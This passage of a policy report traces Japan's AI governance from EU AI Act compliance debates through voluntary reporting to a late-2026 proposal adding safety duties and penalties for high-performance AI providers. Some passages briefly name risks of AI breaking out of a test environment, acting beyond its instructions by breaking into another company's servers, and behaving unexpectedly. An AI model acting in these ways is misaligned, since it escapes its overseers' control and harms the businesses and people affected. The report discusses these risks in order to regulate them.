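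The "Brussels Effect" is the spread of EU rules beyond Europe, as companies follow them to sell in Europe and other governments copy them. The main speakers were Fumiko Kudo of Osaka University, a study group member; Toshiya Jitsuzumi of Chuo University, who had discussed IFI's No. 23 with Ema; Muneki Nemoto of NTT; and Naohiro Furukawa, a lawyer at ABEJA. Kyoko Yoshinaga of Keio University joined the first webinar. Akiko Murakami, head of the AI Safety Institute, and Yoichi Iida of MIC also took part.

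Yoshinaga explained that the EU law applies to any company that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is. It also applies to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output of their systems. Furukawa added that the law could affect other Japanese companies indirectly, through their work for clients. Kudo gave the example of a client that develops a general-purpose model and needs documents from its contractor.

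A Japanese company can also become responsible for a model by fine-tuning it, or training it further. Jitsuzumi explained in July 2025 that the company counts as a provider if its changes take more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the company cannot find out that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. Its duties cover only its own changes. Most ordinary fine-tuning uses far less computing power, so many companies should fall below the threshold.

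According to Tokyo College, Nemoto told the second webinar that NTT applied one definition of AI risk across its group and prohibited worldwide any practice banned in Japan, the United States or the EU. An EU ban therefore affects what NTT does in Japan, which is an example of the Brussels Effect. By July, NTT classed developing or fine-tuning general-purpose models for the EU as high-risk and required staff to report it to the holding company.

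Furukawa said in July that the EU law did not apply to ABEJA because it offered its services only in Japanese, quoted prices individually and had no office in the EU. He said the same of a Japanese-language model that ABEJA published for free, and added that users should handle their own compliance. He acknowledged that the EU had not clearly defined which services target its market, and that ABEJA had relied on practice under EU data protection law.

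His argument is stronger for the custom services than for a model that anyone can download. Tokyo College's *Dealing with the Brussels Effect* (2025), the announcement of that webinar, points out that the law also covers AI that developers provide for free.

The speakers' main advice was to help write the rules. More than 1,000 people took part in drafting the code of practice, but Kudo knew of only about three from Japan: herself, Jitsuzumi and Nemoto. They asked the EU to clarify the position of companies that fine-tune models. Officials replied that the code did not cover this, and the Commission later addressed it in its guidelines. Nemoto was disappointed that his comments on how to calculate computing power had no effect. At the end of the July webinar, Iida thanked Kudo and Jitsuzumi for helping to prevent excessive regulation and for doing work the government could not do alone.

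Furukawa found the code's transparency form easy to complete but thought start-ups would struggle with its security measures. He thought copyright could cause the most trouble, because a developer that collects training data under Japanese law might have to retrain its model before offering it in the EU. He advised developers that plan to sell there to follow EU copyright rules from the start.

Ema said companies operating in the EU would have to submit information whether or not they signed the code. In her view, the code helped them by providing a template, though the AI Office would decide whether their answers were adequate. She urged companies to say what they wanted changed instead of waiting for others to explain the rules.

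At a webinar in December 2024, two weeks before the study group considered its draft report, an audience member asked whether Japan should adopt a law like the EU's. Yoshinaga thought such a law would discourage companies from taking risks, and preferred general guidelines with binding rules for particular sectors. Furukawa thought existing laws could deal with the problems. Jitsuzumi also opposed it, arguing that AI mostly increases existing risks, and that comprehensive regulation should wait until AI creates new kinds of risk or comes close to self-awareness. The webinar report includes no answer from Ema.

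Kudo agreed that existing laws covered much of what was needed, but she thought companies and the government did not share enough information about serious incidents involving general-purpose or advanced models, and that any system for sharing it should have a basis in law. The Act only partly addressed her concern. Article 16 requires the government to analyse cases in which AI has violated people's rights, but developers do not have to report them.

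## From guidelines to proposed penalties, September 2025 to December 2026

The Act required the government to write guidelines and a national plan. The AI Strategic Headquarters adopted the guidelines on 19 December 2025, according to One Asia Lawyers. The cabinet approved the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December, according to the Cabinet Office's English text of the second plan (2026).

The December guidelines implement Article 13 and are not binding. MIC and METI have also kept revising the separate AI Guidelines for Business, which reached version 1.2 in March 2026. One Asia Lawyers warns companies not to treat the lack of penalties as permission to do nothing, because in practice the two sets of guidelines set the standards for their conduct.

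In October 2026, MIC began work on another version of the business guidelines, due in March 2027. It will cover robots and AI agents, which act with little supervision. The proposed measures include giving an agent as few permissions as possible and stopping it when something goes wrong, according to *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版* (2026) on the news site 日本時事新聞.

In June 2026, about six months after adopting the first Basic Plan, the government published a draft revision that highlighted the growing risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Officials had in mind advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026).

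The cabinet approved the second plan on 14 July. Four days earlier, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had described it to the headquarters mainly as a way to promote AI, with public and private investment in robots and industry-specific AI. But she also promised to strengthen the AI Safety Institute and to review the Act and related rules so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office (*人工知能戦略本部*, 2026).

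### Ema, IFI and voluntary reporting

While the government was preparing the first plan, Ema was working on voluntary disclosure under the Hiroshima AI Process, which lets organisations publish reports on how they govern their AI. The reports follow a common framework and appear on a website run by the OECD.

On 27 November 2025, Tokyo College and IFI held an event in Tokyo on how to write such reports. They organised it with another University of Tokyo research centre and the Japan Deep Learning Association, of which Ema is a director. Ema introduced a draft handbook that her laboratory had supervised. The event covered gathering information inside an organisation, preparing a report, getting colleagues to agree on it and running governance meetings, according to Tokyo College's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (2025).

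The programme included short talks from eight companies taking part in the Hiroshima process: Rakuten, SoftBank, Microsoft Japan, KDDI, NEC, NTT, ABEJA and Fujitsu. Fumiko Kudo moderated. The Cabinet Office, MIC and the AI Safety Institute supported the event and sent speakers.

The organisers described voluntary reporting as closely in line with the direction of Japan's AI law. The handbook was therefore an attempt to make soft law work better, but it does not show that Ema opposed binding duties. In 2023, she and her co-authors had accepted in IFI's No. 25 that an international commitment might require new laws.

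A handbook can help willing companies learn how to report, but it does little to get unwilling ones to do so. The eight companies on the programme had chosen to take part, so their experience is a poor guide to how reluctant companies behave.

### The case for soft law and its critics

Kyoko Yoshinaga of Keio University, who had opposed an EU-style law at the December 2024 webinar, explained in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (2025) why she thinks guidelines work in Japan. In her view, companies tend to follow them because ignoring them could damage their reputation, lose them government support or bring stricter rules later. Leading companies often sit on the commissions that write the guidelines, which implicitly commits them to the result. She thinks companies fear harm to their reputation far more than legal penalties.

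She also points out that Japan uses binding law as well as soft law. For example, high-speed trading firms must register and manage their risks, and large online platforms have legal duties of transparency and fairness.

She offers little evidence of compliance. She writes that many technology companies already followed the earlier guidelines, but gives no figures. Her argument also depends partly on the threat of hard law, because companies will comply to avoid stricter rules only if they believe the government would pass them.

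Yoshinaga acknowledges that the model depends on trust and that the government may need stronger regulation if voluntary measures fail. She suggests reviving the principle of "controllability" as AI becomes more autonomous. It was one of the principles that Takaichi, then a minister, proposed to the G7 on Japan's behalf in 2016.

Some critics objected to how the government made its soft law. The Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business group, complained in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* that the consultation on the second plan lasted less than a week. It asked for about a month and said it had made the same complaint about the December guidelines. Yoshinaga argues that broad participation gives the AI Guidelines for Business their legitimacy, but the newer documents have a weaker claim to that legitimacy.

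Others objected to what soft law leaves out. In August 2026, an expert panel approved non-binding government principles on transparency for companies that develop or provide generative AI. The principles respond to fears of copyright infringement. Shimbun Akahata, the Communist Party's newspaper, called them toothless in *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き* (2026) and argued that they neglected rights holders. The party is in opposition, but newspaper publishers had made a similar point in the consultation on the interim report.

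The strongest evidence against relying on cooperation came from the government. In November 2026, officials disclosed that they had made inquiries under Article 16 and that some businesses had not cooperated, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026). They did not name the businesses or describe the inquiries, so it is unclear how common the problem is or whether the companies were foreign. Still, the disclosure shows that concern for reputation does not always lead companies to cooperate, even when a statute directs them to.

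### The review begins

The LDP had raised the idea of penalties in May 2026, a year after the Act passed. The party's white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), proposed moving the debate from how strict regulation should be to how to design trust. Its proposals included possible fines and stronger enforcement under the Act, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026).

By 22 October, the government was considering fines for providers that neglected to prevent cyberattacks or ignored investigations and orders, according to a Yomiuri newspaper report summarised in *日, 변호사·세무사 업무 AI 도입 규제 완화 제도 정비 추진* (2026) by the South Korean outlet iNews24.

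The working group on the Act first met on 28 October, under the government's expert panel on AI strategy. Its founding document cites growing concern that high-performance AI could seriously endanger people's lives, either because someone misuses it or because it behaves unexpectedly. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026) lists its seven members:

| Member | Position |
|---|---|
| George (Joji) Shishido, chair | Professor, University of Tokyo |
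| Naoto Ikegai | Professor, Hitotsubashi University |
| Naoaki Okazaki | Professor, Institute of Science Tokyo |
| Atsushi Okada | Lawyer |
| Keiji Tonomura | Lawyer |
| Yosuke Okada | Chief executive, ABEJA |
| Miho Naganuma | Keidanren, the business federation |

None of them is listed under IFI. Shishido is a law professor who had given evidence to the study group in 2024. Several others had worked with IFI or Ema. Atsushi Okada had commented on IFI's No. 23, and Naganuma had represented NEC at the event on transparency reports.

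The more important link is to the LDP lawyers' draft of February 2024, which Ikegai, Tonomura and Atsushi Okada all worked on. The 2025 Act left out the draft's duties and penalties for frontier developers, and the three now had another chance to consider them. Unlike the 2024 study group, the working group has no member from a consumer organisation.

At the first meeting, members discussed whether Article 16 was working. The published summary does not name the speakers. One said voluntary information-gathering worked in some areas but not in others, and that it might be time to require some disclosure by law. Another pointed out that Article 16 concerns cases where someone's rights have already been violated, and asked whether the government could demand a report when harm was only likely.

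A member observed that Japan's industry-specific laws mostly govern how people use AI, which also leaves the development and testing of models without rules. This gap matters if a model can cause harm before its release, for example by breaking out of a test environment.

Other members did not want an AI law to address problems that privacy law or industry rules could handle. They also warned that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the law applied to them.

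### The proposal of 11 November and the company hearing

At the second meeting, on 11 November, the secretariat saw a strong need for legislation only where AI above a certain level of performance poses one of a set of specified risks. It proposed that existing laws and guidelines deal with everything else.

Within that area, the law would have four elements:

- a duty on AI companies to take safety measures against the specified risks;
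- reports from companies to the government;
- a government power to recommend measures to companies that fall short;
- a power to order those measures, with penalties for disobeying.

The secretariat wanted to begin with companies that provide AI as a service. It thought criminal law, industry rules and guidelines could deal with most problems caused by users.

The working group heard from six companies that day: NTT, the start-up Sakana AI, SoftBank's AI developer SB Intuitions, Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI Japan. The Cabinet Office did not publish Sakana AI's and OpenAI Japan's papers. The companies whose views are public disagreed about how much the law should require, according to 日本時事新聞.

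Anthropic Japan called voluntary efforts by developers insufficient. It supported clear rules and government oversight only for developers of the most advanced models, including binding duties to report serious incidents and publish a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept one another's evaluations and reports, and proposed that reports under the Hiroshima AI Process count towards any legal reporting duty. If the government agreed, the voluntary reports that Ema's handbook teaches companies to write could help them comply with the law.

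Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed duties that companies must meet before offering an AI system. It wanted any reporting requirement to focus on incidents that had caused serious harm in Japan, and to fit with existing rules on reporting cyberattacks. It also wanted safety standards to apply to all companies, regardless of their size, their nationality or whether they release their models' weights.

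SB Intuitions asked the government to request only the information it needs and to protect trade secrets. It also worried that domestic companies would bear the cost of the rules if foreign services escaped them.

Each of these companies has a commercial interest in the result. Anthropic already publishes safety information, so rules based on that practice would cost it less than they would cost a rival that does not yet publish any. If companies had to report only after serious harm, as Google prefers, the government could not demand information about a near miss.

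### Thresholds and foreign providers

The secretariat's papers compared the EU's threshold with a higher one of 10²⁶ operations in California and other US states. At the first meeting, a member objected that the computing power needed for a given level of performance will fall, so Japan should also measure what models can do. The interim report had raised a similar objection in 2025.

The draft outline that officials circulated to the working group on 18 November would cover AI able to play a central role in causing serious harm, without setting a numerical threshold, and might exclude specialised services that pose little risk. This criterion reflects the danger more closely than a computing threshold does, but a company can count computing operations more easily than it can prove that its model would be of little use to a terrorist. The criterion also requires testing the models, which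 helps explain why officials want to expand the AI Safety Institute's role.

The draft's other test is use in Japan, so foreign services would fall under the law if people in Japan used them to a certain extent. Companies that build another company's AI into their own products would probably have lighter duties, because officials think the original provider is better placed to make the AI safe.

The test of use in Japan determines which companies the law covers, but it doesn't give officials a way to enforce the law against them. On 11 November, Kyodo News said it was unresolved how American AI companies would be treated, according to IT Home's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026), a Chinese summary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have Japanese businesses that officials can contact and that have something to lose. A provider with no staff or assets in Japan could ignore an order much more easily.

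At the first meeting, members raised a related problem with models whose weights can be downloaded. The draft places duties on those who provide AI services. If a developer only publishes a model's weights and criminals run the model on their own computers, the government may have no service provider to issue orders to.

### The outline of 27 November

The government presented the outline of a bill on 27 November. It wants to finish the bill soon and submit it to the Diet, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The table compares the Act with the proposed amendment, using the draft of 18 November and Kyodo's account of the final outline, as summarised by IT Home in *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026).

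| | Act of 2025 | Proposed amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Any business that develops, provides or uses AI | Providers of high-performance AI with a certain number of users in Japan would have additional duties |
| Safety | Guidelines | A legal duty to take safeguards |
| Information | Businesses must cooperate, but the Act does not punish refusal | Providers must report serious harm and answer government demands, with penalties for failing to do so |
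| Inadequate safeguards | Guidance and advice | A recommendation, then an order, then a penalty |

Providers would have to make their AI refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They would also have to stop it from taking actions that exceed its instructions, such as breaking into another company's servers.

If an AI agent broke into a server and caused serious harm, its provider would have to report the incident. Officials could demand more information and recommend changes, and could order those changes if the provider ignored the recommendation. The provider would risk a penalty for failing to report or disobeying the order, but not merely because its safeguards had failed.

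Officials call these penalties indirect because they punish defiance of the government rather than how a company develops or uses AI. They are milder than the fines for neglecting safeguards that the Yomiuri had reported in October. At the first meeting, members had also raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct criminal penalties where public safety was at stake.

*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, an article on the technology site Paktechstan (Faisal, 2026), reports proposed fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) and prison terms of up to a year. Officials could also inspect companies and publicly name those that ignored recommendations or orders. These details are less certain than the rest of the outline, because the 18 November draft did not specify the penalties and neither Jiji's nor Kyodo's account mentions the figures.

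If the figures are right, the maximum fine would be lower than California's $1 million and far below the EU's. A fine of that size would mean little to a large AI company. Inspections, prison or public naming might matter more. A power to name companies would also settle the doubt about whether Article 16 allows naming them.

### What remains of the light approach

The draft keeps the policy of promoting AI. It rejects general regulation of AI development and use, as well as a single law for every kind of AI risk. Recruitment, privacy and copyright would stay under existing laws and guidelines, and people and companies that only use AI would face no new penalties. The Tokyo retailer that ranks job applicants with AI would have the same duties as before.

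The same is probably true of a voice-cloning service that fraudsters use. It is a specialised product, and the proposed duties concern cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI that behaves unexpectedly on a scale that disrupts society. If the company ignored an inquiry about the fraud, officials would still have only Article 16. The amendment would fix the weakness in that article for the most powerful AI but not for most other services.

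The government is also loosening some rules. The reform council that met on 22 October plans to clarify how AI can do work that Japanese law reserves for lawyers, tax accountants and other licensed professionals, according to iNews24.

Officials have yet to set the level of performance and the number of users that would bring a provider under the law. Faisal expects the bill to reach the Diet in the ordinary session of 2027, which usually opens in January.
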